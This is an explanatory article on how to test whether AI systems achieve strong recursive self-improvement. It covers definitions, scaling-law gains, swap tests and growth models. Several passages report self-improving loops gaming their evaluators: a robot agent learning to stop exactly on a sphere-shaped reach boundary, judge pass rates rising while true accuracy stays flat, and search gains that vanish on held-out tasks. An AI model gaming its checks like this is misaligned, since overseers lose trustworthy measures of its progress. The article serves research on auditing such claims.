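# Strong recursive self-improvement: how to tell repeated step changes in AI design from incremental tuning

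## What strong recursive self-improvement would be

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system's improvements raise its ability to produce further improvements. The strong hypothesis is that an AI system could repeatedly find large improvements to its own architecture, learning algorithm and hardware efficiency, with each making the next easier to find. The gains would also hold outside the tests used to select them and would not soon level off. Researchers do not agree on what RSI means, so "strong" is only a working label. The alternative is incremental tuning, in which a person or program keeps adjusting the settings of a design whose basic form never changes, and the gains get smaller. The two can look alike on a chart of test scores for quite a while.

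### What there is to improve in a language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The model's architecture specifies which numbers it multiplies together, in what order, and how information moves from one part of the text to another. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

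The learning algorithm is the rule that changes the weights. It compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next, expresses the error as a single number, the loss, and works out which way to move each weight so that the loss falls. In the simplest version, gradient descent, one step is

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, and ∇L for its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The factor η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. Laboratories use more elaborate step rules, called optimizers, and in later stages of training they swap the goal of predicting text for others, such as a reward for a correct proof or a working program.

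Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For today's standard architecture, a common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The chips used for training carry out thousands of multiplications in parallel but lose much of their time to moving numbers in and out of memory. Kernels, the small programs that run single operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip, largely determine how much time is lost.

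A gain at one of these levels can partly substitute for a gain at another, since halving the compute a method needs is roughly equivalent to doubling the number of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. As a simple measure, it uses the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. It estimates that this time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year if the decline is spread evenly. The figure does not show whether a few large discoveries or hundreds of small adjustments produced the decline.

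### Tuning a learning rate, replacing an architecture

Tuning the learning rate is a good example of a small adjustment. If the rate is too large, each step overshoots and the loss fluctuates or diverges. If it is too small, the run uses up its compute before the model has learned much. Engineers look for a good range between these extremes by trying values on short runs or small models. The search can be worth a lot of money, since a bad value ruins a run. But once the rate is close to its best value, more searching yields next to nothing, and knowing the value does little to help anyone find the next improvement, apart from the compute it saves. An AI system could run the whole search alone and try more values than any engineer would, but it would reach the same limit.

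A change of architecture, from recurrent networks to transformers, made current language models possible. Until the late 2010s, the usual network for text was recurrent. It read one token at a time and kept a fixed-size summary of what it had read, which it rewrote after every token. Because the network had to process tokens in order, a chip could not work on all the tokens of a text in parallel. Anything useful in the first token also had to last through 999 rewrites to reach the thousandth. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, has no running summary. It uses an operation called attention, which lets each position in the text draw directly on every earlier position, and during training it processes all positions at once. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so long texts take a lot of computation, but the comparisons are matrix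 multiplications, which the chips do best.

The transformer was a different kind of gain. Its lead over recurrent networks grew with scale, which made it worthwhile to train models of a size nobody had tried. It also opened a new range of designs, whose settings, including the learning rate, engineers then had to tune again. A search over learning rates for a recurrent network will never find the transformer, however long it runs, because the transformer is outside its search space, the set of designs the search can express and try.

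The line between a step change and incremental tuning is less clear than the example suggests. Researchers had added attention to recurrent translation networks several years before 2017, and the transformer would have had much less of an advantage without chips built for parallel arithmetic. Examined closely, a step change may look like one more modification in a long series. The size of the gain, and whether it grows or shrinks as compute increases, are therefore better criteria than novelty.

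### From Good's argument to seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good expected later machines to rest on principles he declined to guess, which puts his idea closer to new architectures than to better settings for existing ones.

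The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separates three claims: that there will be AI of human level, that AI beyond the human level will follow, and that this AI will soon produce something far beyond itself. The last claim depends on his "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham (2026) quotes this thesis in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of the field's vocabulary. If designing the next system gets harder faster than the designers get better, progress slows instead of exploding, and Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to Good directly. Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which designers of constant quality run on ever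 faster chips and so shorten each design cycle. Either could happen without the other. The distinction matters for the strong hypothesis because it covers hardware too, and a faster chip by itself gives the same designer more time but no better ideas.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to turn the speculation into algorithms. His own account, *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026), dates the first concrete ones to his diploma thesis, which applied genetic programming (evolving programs by variation and selection) to itself to evolve better ways of evolving programs. From 1994 he worked on policies that contain their own learning algorithm and can modify the way they modify themselves, within a procedure that makes them find changes that keep raising the reward per unit of time. The Gödel machine, a design that rewrites itself only when a proof justifies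 the change, followed in 2003. For "true" RSI, Schmidhuber requires a system to start from a learning algorithm in a universal programming language and be able to alter that code in any computable way, which is much more than learning to adjust settings such as mutation rates. He adds that full RSI will also need hardware that improves itself. His standard for true RSI concerns what a system is free to change, so a program could meet it and still find only small gains.

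Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s and probably coined it. He used "seed AI" for a system designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. He expected recursive self-improvement to matter only once the system already had considerable general intelligence, so it could not be a shortcut to building a capable AI.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, draws a sharper distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. In the weak form, software optimizes its parameters but keeps the same underlying algorithm. In the strong, or recursive, form, software could replace its whole algorithm with a different approach, do so several times, and each time produce a version that is better at making the next. In his view, engineering a faster kind of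 memory qualifies as strong self-improvement, but buying more memory does not. He knew of no working example of strong self-improvement at the time.

### Three meanings of one term

The term has since taken on several meanings. In a note for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, the researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham sorted the current definitions. All of them involve some feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, count any such feedback. Others, such as the researcher Nathan Lambert, require feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. A third group reserves the term for full autonomy. Its main text is *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They use the term for an AI system that can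 design and develop its own successor without human help, and they add, "We are not there yet". Cunningham records that in the same month Clark described both this "maximalist" version and a looser, "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of the AI laboratories.

The same fact can therefore count as proof of RSI, as no evidence of it, or as inconclusive, depending on the definition. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. If RSI means any feedback from AI into its own development, this is enough to show that it has arrived. If RSI means full autonomy, it has not arrived, because people still choose most of the research directions. If RSI means super-exponential growth, the figure is inconclusive, because a share of code doesn't measure growth. Whitfill and Cunningham stopped using the term for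 technical purposes. They and their co-authors ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning whether AI progress would speed up even if human labor, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing.

The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* draws another distinction, between "easy" and "hard" RSI. In easy RSI, AI systems become good enough at research to replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems. GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch would be an example. In hard RSI, an AI redesigns itself by some means other than changing its weights, keeping the same memories and goals but running on more efficient machinery. The example, which its author calls completely unrealistic, is a transformer that replaces one of its standard building blocks with a different type of network and somehow still works. Commenters replied that easy and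 hard RSI are two ends of a continuum, and one asked how a "new version of itself" differs from a successor.

The strong hypothesis concerns the size of the gains and what they lead to, so it hardly matters whether a system keeps its identity through a redesign. "Hard" describes the difficulty of preserving that identity. A system that trains its successor from scratch could discover an improvement as large as the transformer, while one that rebuilds itself with all its memories intact could save only two percent of its compute.

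### Five conditions

The strong claim has five parts, any of which could be false while others are true. The gains have to be step changes, they have to recur, each has to help produce the next, they have to hold up outside the tests used to select them, and they must not plateau soon.

A step change is an improvement far larger than adjusting an existing design usually yields. It typically alters how performance scales or opens a new range of designs. Yampolskiy borrows a similar contrast from computer science, where a faster algorithm may run in a fixed fraction of the old time, or its running time may grow more slowly as problems get larger. He also warns that constant factors, which theory ignores, can decide which algorithm is faster in practice, and the same applies to AI. A long run of small gains can therefore be worth more than a single discovery, but it would be evidence for a hypothesis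 other than strong recursive self-improvement.

The definition of strong recursive self-improvement (RSI) must specify repeated step changes because one great discovery doesn't guarantee another. Yampolskiy treats a system capable of a single fundamental improvement as the most trivial case of RSI, and he leaves open whether there is a limit to how many significant rewrites any software can achieve. An AI that invented the successor to the transformer would show that AI can produce a step change, but whether it could produce a second would still be conjecture.

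A series of step changes need not compound. Human science has produced many large discoveries with brains that stayed about the same, and a fixed AI system with enough compute might likewise find one good design after another without getting better at searching. Improvements compound only if they also improve the part of the system that proposes changes. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Either effect can be weak. They consider the possibility that AI advances quickly at particular kinds of optimization but not at every kind of algorithmic improvement. A system could then become excellent at writing kernels without getting any closer to finding the next architecture.

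The fourth condition guards against overfitting, in which a search exploits the peculiarities of its own test. If a system tries a thousand variants that are equally good, one will score highest by chance, and its apparent improvement will vanish on fresh tasks. Repeating the search accumulates these false gains. A gain can also be real but narrow, as when the system gets better only at benchmarks of AI research, or gains in one field what it loses in another. Improvement is always relative to some evaluator, and Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) make this part of their definition in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. They found that nearly all the papers study bounded self-refinement, which is improvement against a fixed external standard. In what they call open-ended RSI, the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement itself. An outside observer then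 needs independent tests even more, since a rising score may only reflect a change in the criteria.

Yampolskiy's example of a plateau is a program that optimizes other programs for speed and is then run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20 percent faster and the second 3 percent, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. The numbers are illustrative, but this pattern of shrinking gains is common, and it can occur even when improvements compound. If each round makes the improver 10 percent better at finding improvements, but the remaining ones become 20 percent harder to find, then every improvement helps with the next and the yield still falls by about 8 percent a round. Shortages can have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues list human labor, compute for experiments, compute for running the AI researchers, training data and training compute as possible bottlenecks,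 and they expect that the strength of the feedback will probably change over time. They add that an acceleration that lasted only a while would still be notable, which is why the condition says "soon". Physics presumably sets some final limit, as Chalmers grants, but the strong claim needs only many rounds of large gains before any such limit takes effect.

### Why autonomy is a separate question

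None of the five conditions depends on whether people take part. A fully automated laboratory could spend a year tuning learning rates and make only incremental progress. Researchers and AI systems working together might meet all five conditions by finding a series of architectures, each of which makes the team much better at finding the next. Chen and colleagues classify systems separately by what they improve and by who validates the improvement, which can be a person who reviews each change, a person who audits an automatic signal, or nobody.

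The economic definitions are consistent with this. Cunningham and colleagues use "R&D automatability" to mean that AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least as good as those human researchers make at equal cost. They stress that this does not amount to self-sustaining acceleration, because returns may diminish no matter how little the researchers cost. Self-sustaining acceleration is defined with human labor held constant, so people can still be doing research while it happens.

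Autonomy matters in practice because it affects whether the conditions are met. If every experiment has to wait for a person's judgment, a shortage of people can bring on the plateau. Evidence from teams of people and AIs is also harder to interpret. When a model writes the code, runs the experiments and suggests a dozen variants, and a researcher picks the one that works, the result may be a step change, but it can be unclear how much the AI contributed and whether a better AI would have got there sooner.

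## Tests for a step change and for compounding gains

Researchers can test whether a better AI would have found an improvement sooner by giving an earlier and a later AI the same starting point and budget, then comparing what they produce. They can check separately whether the improvement is a step change by examining the improvement itself, without knowing who or what found it.

### Size against a tuned baseline

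The usual measure of an improvement's size is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute must grow to match the new method's result. If a new method reaches a given loss with 10²¹ operations and the old one needs 3 × 10²¹, the gain is 3.

That number depends on how well the old method was tuned. Optimizers are a clear example, because researchers keep proposing new ones and nearly everyone compares them with AdamW, which *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) describes as the standard optimizer for pretraining language models. AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to scale that weight's step to the size of its recent gradients. Inventors of rival optimizers have claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and Hall (2025)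 compared ten optimizers at four model sizes and found that many of the real speedups over a well-tuned AdamW were smaller than claimed. Unequal tuning is one of the two faults they find in earlier comparisons. If someone spends a month tuning a new optimizer but runs AdamW on its default settings, the measured speedup mostly reflects the extra tuning.

The other fault is a limited or misleading evaluation. The ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in a run, as the learning rate decays, so a comparison halfway through may give the wrong result. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that settings imposed by popular codebases, such as the weight decay and the final learning rate, also changed the ranking substantially. As training runs got longer, AdamW narrowed the lead of another optimizer, SOAP, and eventually passed it.

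The baseline also needs an equal search budget. If an AI system tries 500 variants of a new design and keeps the best, the fair comparison is with the best of 500 variants of the old design.

### Behavior at larger scale

A threefold efficiency gain on a small model may be threefold, thirtyfold or absent on a large one. Yampolskiy borrows a relevant distinction from computer science, calling an efficiency gain "linear" if the old and new algorithms belong to the same complexity class and "fundamental" if they belong to different ones. His example classes, P and NP, are very broad. The finer classes of big-O notation, which group algorithms by how fast their running time grows with input size, are more useful for AI.

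One program sorts a list of n items in n² steps, and another does it in 100 × n × log₂n steps. The multiplier of 100 makes the second program slower on short lists. The two tie at about 1,000 items, and at a million items the second is about 500 times faster. Doubling the speed of the first program would move the tie to about 2,200 items, but it would still be slower on every longer list.

For language models, the counterpart of running time is a scaling law, an empirical formula for how the loss falls as training compute grows. A simple version is

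L = E + kC^(−a)

where C is the training compute, E is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to the results of many runs. All the numbers in the rest of this example are illustrative. With a = 0.05, doubling the compute removes only 3.4 percent of the loss above the floor, and halving that part of the loss takes about a million times more compute. A difference in loss that looks negligible on a chart can therefore be worth a great deal.

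Suppose a new method needs half as much compute as the old one to reach the same loss. Its loss at compute C is then E + k(2C)^(−a), which is the old method's loss at compute 2C. The gain is a factor of 2 at every model size. A kernel that halves the running time gives a gain of this kind.

Now suppose that the new method instead raises the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06, and that the two methods tie at some compute C₀. Relative to the tie, the loss above the floor falls as (C/C₀)^(−0.06) for the new method and as (C/C₀)^(−0.05) for the old one. To match what the new method does with compute C, the old method needs a larger amount, C_old, such that

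(C_old/C₀)^0.05 = (C/C₀)^0.06, and so C_old/C = (C/C₀)^0.2

The left side of the last equation is the compute-equivalent gain. It is about 2.5 at 100 times C₀ and 10 at 100,000 times C₀, and it keeps rising with compute. Below the tie at C₀, the new method is worse. At a hundredth of C₀ the gain is 0.4, so a researcher who tests ideas only on small models would reject this one. An automated search that selects on short, low-compute runs would reject it too, and would also keep ideas that help only at small scale.

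A new method could also lower the floor E. Once the new method's loss drops below the old floor, the old method cannot match it with any amount of compute, so the compute-equivalent gain is infinite.

The optimizers that Wen and Hall tested show the opposite pattern. The matrix-based ones, which process a layer's gradients as a matrix instead of one number at a time, had a speedup of 1.4 times on models with 100 million weights but only 1.1 times on models with 1.2 billion. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, methods that use only the sign of the gradient could beat AdamW with large enough batches, but lost that advantage on bigger models. Two other optimizers in the same comparison, AdEMAMix and MARS, did best at the larger scale, so gains don't always fade as models grow.

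Scaling tests are expensive because confirming a tenfold gain directly means training the old method with ten times the compute. Nobody is likely to pay for that with the largest models, so claims about them rest on extrapolation from smaller runs, where an exponent is easy to get wrong. In the example above, the gain rises only from 1 to 1.6 over the first factor of ten beyond the tie, and a poorly tuned baseline could produce a difference of that size with no change in the exponent.

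### Transfer, search space and where to draw the line

An improvement that a search selected on one set of tasks has to work on others. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a study of how researchers evaluate self-improving systems, collects cases where one didn't. One case involves RRSI, a method for evolving harnesses, the code that coordinates a model's tools and actions. Its developers ran a version without its restraints against overfitting. That version scored 92.8 on the tasks that guided the search, the best result of any version. On tasks of a different kind it scored 40.3, within a point of the original harness's score.

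Architectures and learning algorithms need the equivalent test on other data, model sizes and kinds of task. The transformer began as a translation model and later worked for images and audio too, which is strong evidence that its advantage depended little on features specific to translation.

Checking whether an improvement lay outside the original search space requires a description of that space, preferably written before the search began. A space of learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of layers can be described in a few lines. For an AI agent that writes Python, the check is close to meaningless because the agent can express any program. Researchers can still test whether the old search would have reached the design in practice by running that search again with, say, ten times its original budget.

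The size of a gain and how it scales matter more than whether the design is of a new kind, even when the answer to that is clear. Most designs of a new kind are worse than the ones they are meant to replace, and a large gain can go unfound in a familiar design space for years because everyone copied the same bad default.

The line between a step change and an increment can fairly be called arbitrary. The mathematics gives no reason to draw it at threefold or tenfold, and twenty-five improvements of 10 percent each multiply to nearly elevenfold. Even a change in the exponent can be trivial. If the exponent rose from 0.05 to 0.0501, the gain at 100,000 times C₀ would be about 2 percent.

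The complaint is right about the label, but the two kinds of progress still support different forecasts. Twenty-five small gains from adjusting a fixed design use up some of the improvement available in that design, and they are no reason to expect twenty-five more. A gain that grows with compute is worth more in each larger run. Researchers can address the complaint by choosing a threshold before they see the results and publishing the whole curve of gain against compute, so that readers can apply a different threshold. If moving the threshold from threefold to fivefold changes the verdict on a system, the evidence for that verdict was weak.

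### Five claims about an improvement process

A discovery could pass every test so far without making its discoverer any better at finding the next one. Showing that gains compound therefore requires evidence about the process. Chen, Zhu and Zheng separate five claims that researchers tend to conflate. They call the procedure that proposes changes the "improver". They also distinguish the development score, which guides the choice of changes, from an audit, which measures the result independently of those choices. Held-out tasks are those that were not used in selection.

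| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The final system is better than the initial one | A gain on held-out tasks, with equal evaluation budgets and a grader whose errors are independent of the development judge's |
| Accumulation | Performance rises over successive rounds | An audit of each retained version on one fixed set of tasks |
| Repeatability | The process yields gains when it starts again from the same point | At least two independent reruns of the whole loop, with audited results and their spread |
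| Improver gain | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test: both improvers work from the same start with the same budget |
| Compounding | The improver's gains themselves grow | Repeated swap tests over a stated number of rounds, with the total cost |

A later claim can be true even when an earlier one is false. A loop can produce a reliable gain by the end without improving at every round, and a later improver can be better than an earlier one even in a run where scores have stalled. The product, accumulation and repeatability claims can all be true with an improver that never changes, and many useful systems work this way. Yudkowsky, followed by Yampolskiy, calls this non-recursive optimization, in which one component optimizes another.

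Testing each round on external benchmarks can reveal a plateau that doesn't show in the development score. Over three rounds, a system called ECG-RSI cut its error rate on the development set, which supplied its feedback, from 39.63 to 21.33 percent. Its gains on seven external benchmarks over the same rounds were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points, and it did worse on three of the benchmarks in the last round.

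None of the five claims sets a minimum size for the gains. A system could pass repeated swap tests even if each of its discoveries saved only half a percent of compute, so a test of compounding can't replace the tests for a step change.

### How a loop can seem to improve

Chen, Zhu and Zheng analyze a loop that cannot improve anything. It generates 99 variants of one system, each exactly as good as the original, and scores each variant on a development set. The scores contain random noise, and the loop adopts any variant that beats the best score so far.

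The number of adoptions follows from a simple argument. Among the first i scores, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the i-th score sets a new record with probability 1/i. The original system has the first score, and the expected number of adoptions among the 99 variants is

1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

If the noise follows a normal distribution, the highest of 100 scores lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, and that difference will appear as the loop's gain. Suppose the score is a pass rate on 100 tasks, and the system has an even chance of solving each. One standard deviation is then five percentage points, so a system that stays at 50 percent will appear to climb to about 62 or 63 percent. An unbiased audit on fresh tasks would show an average gain of zero. The apparent gain grows with the number of useless proposals, and with 1,000 of them the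 expected number of adoptions is 6.5.

The calculation is a reference point for real loops, not a bound on them. It assumes independent errors, but variants tested on the same tasks tend to have correlated errors, and if those errors were identical the loop would adopt nothing. The effect also appears in practice. When the developers of a system called Athanor retested 23 of their best candidates, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones in 19 cases. Besides auditing on fresh tasks, researchers can run the loop with shuffled feedback to measure how much apparent gain selection produces alone. They can also adopt a change only when its lead is too large for noise to explain.

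Fresh tasks do not help if the grader is wrong in the same way as before. Many loops use a language model as the judge, and such judges can have systematic biases, for instance towards long or plausible answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng write λ for the degree to which the audit grader shares the development judge's bias. It is 0 for a grader whose errors have nothing to do with that bias, and 1 for the same judge used in the same way. If the audit has no other systematic error, then on average

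audited gain = true gain + λ × (increase in the judge's bias)

If a search makes answers longer until the development judge overrates them by 10 points more than at the start, an audit grader with λ = 0.5 will overstate the system's improvement by 5 points.

In a self-play study by Zhou, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while hidden accuracy, measured by exact match with the right answer, stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so switching to another company's model doesn't guarantee independence. Estimating λ requires comparing the grader with a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as the results of running the code, experts whose agreement has been measured, or a fixed set of labeled answers.

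Evaluators made of ordinary code have weaknesses too. In one simulated robotics experiment, a loop kept only changes that passed replays, paired trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. Changes continued to pass for 123 rounds, but the robot never completed the target task. The program that judged its reach used a sphere as the boundary, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the surface.

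### The swap test

Even if the scores are accurate, a single run can't show why gains get larger. A self-improving loop changes the system and the improver together, so a later improver always works on a later system. The improver may have become better, or the system may have reached a state that is easier to improve.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate this with two systems, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver raises the score by 0.1 when it starts from A and by 0.8 when it starts from B.

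| | Starting from system A | Starting from system B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 (not observed) |
| Later improver | 0.1 (not observed) | 0.8 (observed) |

The two improvers are identical, but the run covers only two of the four cells, the earlier improver with A and the later improver with B. The gain therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.8, and the improver appears to have become eight times as good. If the unobserved values were instead 0.1 for the earlier improver on B and 0.8 for the later improver on A, the whole increase would be due to the improver, and the run would look exactly the same. When the state of the system fully determines which improver works on it, more runs of the same kind can't distinguish these cases, because they never include the missing cells. Shrinking gains are also ambiguous, since they can occur when a system is close to its ceiling even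 while the improver gets better.

A swap test compares an earlier improver with a later one. Researchers make two copies of one starting system, let each improver work on one copy with the same budget, and then audit the two successors. In an experiment with a system called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to a copy of a released system and the updated improver added 7.2. The start and the budget were the same, so neither can explain the difference. Few published studies have run such a comparison.

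The two copies must be identical, because equal scores are not enough, as A and B show. With only one run on each side, the result could be luck. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also requires the later improver to achieve a positive gain, as well as an advantage over the earlier one. If the earlier improver makes a system 5 points worse and the later one makes it 2 points worse, the later one has a 3-point advantage but still makes the system worse.

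A more common experiment compares a full run in which the improver may change with one in which it stays frozen. That shows whether letting the improver change helps overall. But the two runs produce different systems as they go, so the comparison can't show that the later improver would beat the earlier one if both started from the same system.

In a swap test, a laboratory would give each of two generations of its AI model the same training code, data and compute, then compare the models they build. At full scale, this would require two training runs mainly for the sake of measurement. Small-scale runs are affordable, but they leave open whether the gains would survive scaling.

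One positive swap test establishes an improver gain. Establishing compounding takes a series of positive tests, and the researchers must say in advance which quantity they expect to grow. If every generation is 10 percent more productive than the one before, productivity grows exponentially but the percentage advantage stays the same, so the result counts as growth only if they named productivity.

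A swap test also can't show where the later improver came from. If engineers rewrote it by hand in the interval, it might easily outperform the earlier one even though the system contributed nothing to its own improvement.

### Less work for the next improvement

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, closes that gap with a criterion based on work, measured for a computer by counting operations. A system shows "positive recursive gain" if two conditions hold. First, it must help produce its successor, which an experimenter can check by altering part of the system and seeing whether the production of the successor changes. Second, the successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires this gain to continue along a chain of systems, each helping to produce the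 next.

"Comparable" here is relative to the system that makes the improvement. A fixed target would make the test too easy. A system that scores 80 on a benchmark will usually reach 85 with less work than one that scores 60, simply because it starts closer.

This criterion and the swap test can give different results. In the earlier case, the improver gets 10 percent better each round and the remaining improvements get 20 percent harder to find. The later improver does better in every swap test because it achieves more from any given start with the same budget. But the next comparable improvement takes about 9 percent more work than the last, so the chain fails Sunehag's criterion. The opposite can happen with systems A and B. If A helped produce B, and B is easier to improve, the next gain takes less work, so the chain meets the criterion even though the improver is no better than before.

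The strong hypothesis is that each improvement makes the next easier to find. Sunehag's criterion matches that wording more closely than the swap test does, but the swap test is more useful for finding out why a chain passes or fails. If a chain fails the criterion but passes the swap tests, its improvers are getting better, though not fast enough to keep up with the difficulty of the problem.

Sunehag also points out that improvements of a fixed size can't keep taking fewer steps forever. If such an improvement takes 1,000 steps at first, and each generation saves at least one step, there can be at most 999 reductions in a row. To go on for longer, the chain has to move to larger improvements or change the information that the system receives. This limit still allows a long run of large gains.

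In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose a test for robots that examines the system's contribution to its own improvement more closely. If a robot arm keeps missing the same grasp, adding a corrected grasp to its training data is a repair. The rule that decides which failed grasps need correction is part of the learning procedure, and whatever revises that rule is the improver. The test has two rounds.

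In the first round, two versions of the improver receive the same new kinds of failure. One version can use what it learned from earlier repairs, while the other's knowledge is frozen at its earlier state. Each devises a learning procedure, which the experimenters use to train otherwise identical robots. If the robots trained with the first version's procedure do better, the earlier repairs have made the improver better at devising learning procedures. So far, the experiment is a swap test one level higher, since it compares improvers by how well robots learn with their procedures.

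In the second round, the winning improver produces two separate revisions of itself from the same repair records, one with the acquired knowledge and one without it. The revision made with the knowledge must beat both the other revision and the unrevised improver. Without the comparison to the unrevised improver, an improver that used the knowledge to change nothing could pass if its revision without the knowledge made it worse. An improver that passes both rounds has used what it learned from earlier improvements to improve itself again.

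Luo and colleagues estimate that this takes about 1,200 practice attempts on real hardware per repetition, not counting evaluation and resets, and they found no physical study that had isolated such a gain. Knowledge is simple to withhold when it is stored in a file of notes or a separate piece of code, but when it is spread through the weights of a neural network, restoring the earlier weights also changes the improver, which was supposed to stay the same. The second round would then need a different control. Language models that learn by updating their weights would have the same problem.

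### Faster progress on the calendar

The most readily available evidence about AI research is that new models and better results are arriving at shorter intervals, but this satisfies neither the swap test nor Sunehag's criterion. A laboratory that doubles its staff and chips may halve the time to the next improvement even though the improvement takes as much work as before and the improver is no better.

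When AI agents take over work from researchers, each improvement can require less human effort but more machine computation. Sunehag therefore counts the two separately. A project isn't finished until both the human work and the machine work are done, so it takes at least as long as the slower of the two. The minimum time for each is the amount of work divided by the rate at which people or machines can do it.

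Suppose an improvement takes 10,000 researcher-hours and 1 million chip-hours. The laboratory has 1,000 researcher-hours and 1 million chip-hours each week, so the work takes at least ten weeks. For the next comparable improvement, agents do most of the coding and run many more experiments. It takes 2,500 researcher-hours and 4 million chip-hours, and the minimum falls to four weeks. Progress is now two and a half times as fast but uses four times as many chip-hours. Chips are now the bottleneck, so cutting researcher-hours further would save no time. Growth models address whether this kind of speedup can sustain itself.

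Part of a newer model's advantage may also come from the work of people outside the laboratory and from other companies' AI systems, even if its predecessor was no better at research than earlier models. This can happen because selected public code goes into the training data of later models. Sunehag cites GitHub, the code-hosting service, which reported 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier.

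The calendar record can't replace a swap test either, because the starting point and the budget change along with the improver. The later AI starts from a later codebase, with more chips, more data and a longer list of known dead ends. A fall in the cost per improvement is somewhat better evidence than a fall in the time, but Luo and colleagues note that it can also come from reused infrastructure or easier tasks.

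Measuring progress by calendar time can also hide a real gain. If a laboratory's improver became twice as efficient in the same year that its chip supply halved, improvements would arrive at the old pace. Only a comparison of the old and new improvers, from the same starting point and with the same budget, would reveal the gain.

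## What growth models say about compounding and plateaus

Even an AI that wins every swap test may not keep up with the rising difficulty of finding improvements. Economists study this problem with growth models, equations that link the pace of discovery to the people, machines and earlier discoveries behind it. These models treat progress as smooth, so they don't distinguish one large discovery from fifty small ones. They do give conditions under which improvements of any size lead to acceleration, and they show several ways that acceleration can stop.

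### The loop and its condition

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ the amount by which it improves in a year. In Jones's model, Ȧ depends on the number of researchers and on A itself. Earlier discoveries can speed up new ones by supplying better tools, or slow them down by using up the easy ideas.

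An elasticity measures the strength of such an effect as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A is 0.5, a 1 percent rise in A makes the yearly improvement 0.5 percent larger. But the growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by A, so it falls by about 0.5 percent. With a fixed number of researchers, growth speeds up only if the elasticity is above one. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below one, which is why steady growth there takes more and more research.

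AI adds a second route from A to Ȧ. With a more efficient algorithm, the same training compute yields a more capable model, and a more capable model helps to find the next improvement. The strength of a route is the product of the elasticities along it, and the routes add up. Writing C for capability, self-sustaining acceleration requires

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, as in Jones's model. The next, ε(Ȧ, C), is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when AI becomes 1 percent more capable. The last, ε(C, A), is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. Training compute and human labor stay fixed throughout.

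Some made-up numbers show how demanding this is. With elasticities of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 13 percent. Growth keeps slowing even though AI contributes as much to the total as past discoveries do and each model is a better researcher than the last. If the 0.8 elasticity rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1, and each doubling of A would raise the growth rate by 7 percent.

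### Fifteen percent against nine

To use real numbers, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes that the product of three factors must exceed one: the return to research, how strongly research effort responds to capability, and how strongly capability responds to efficiency.

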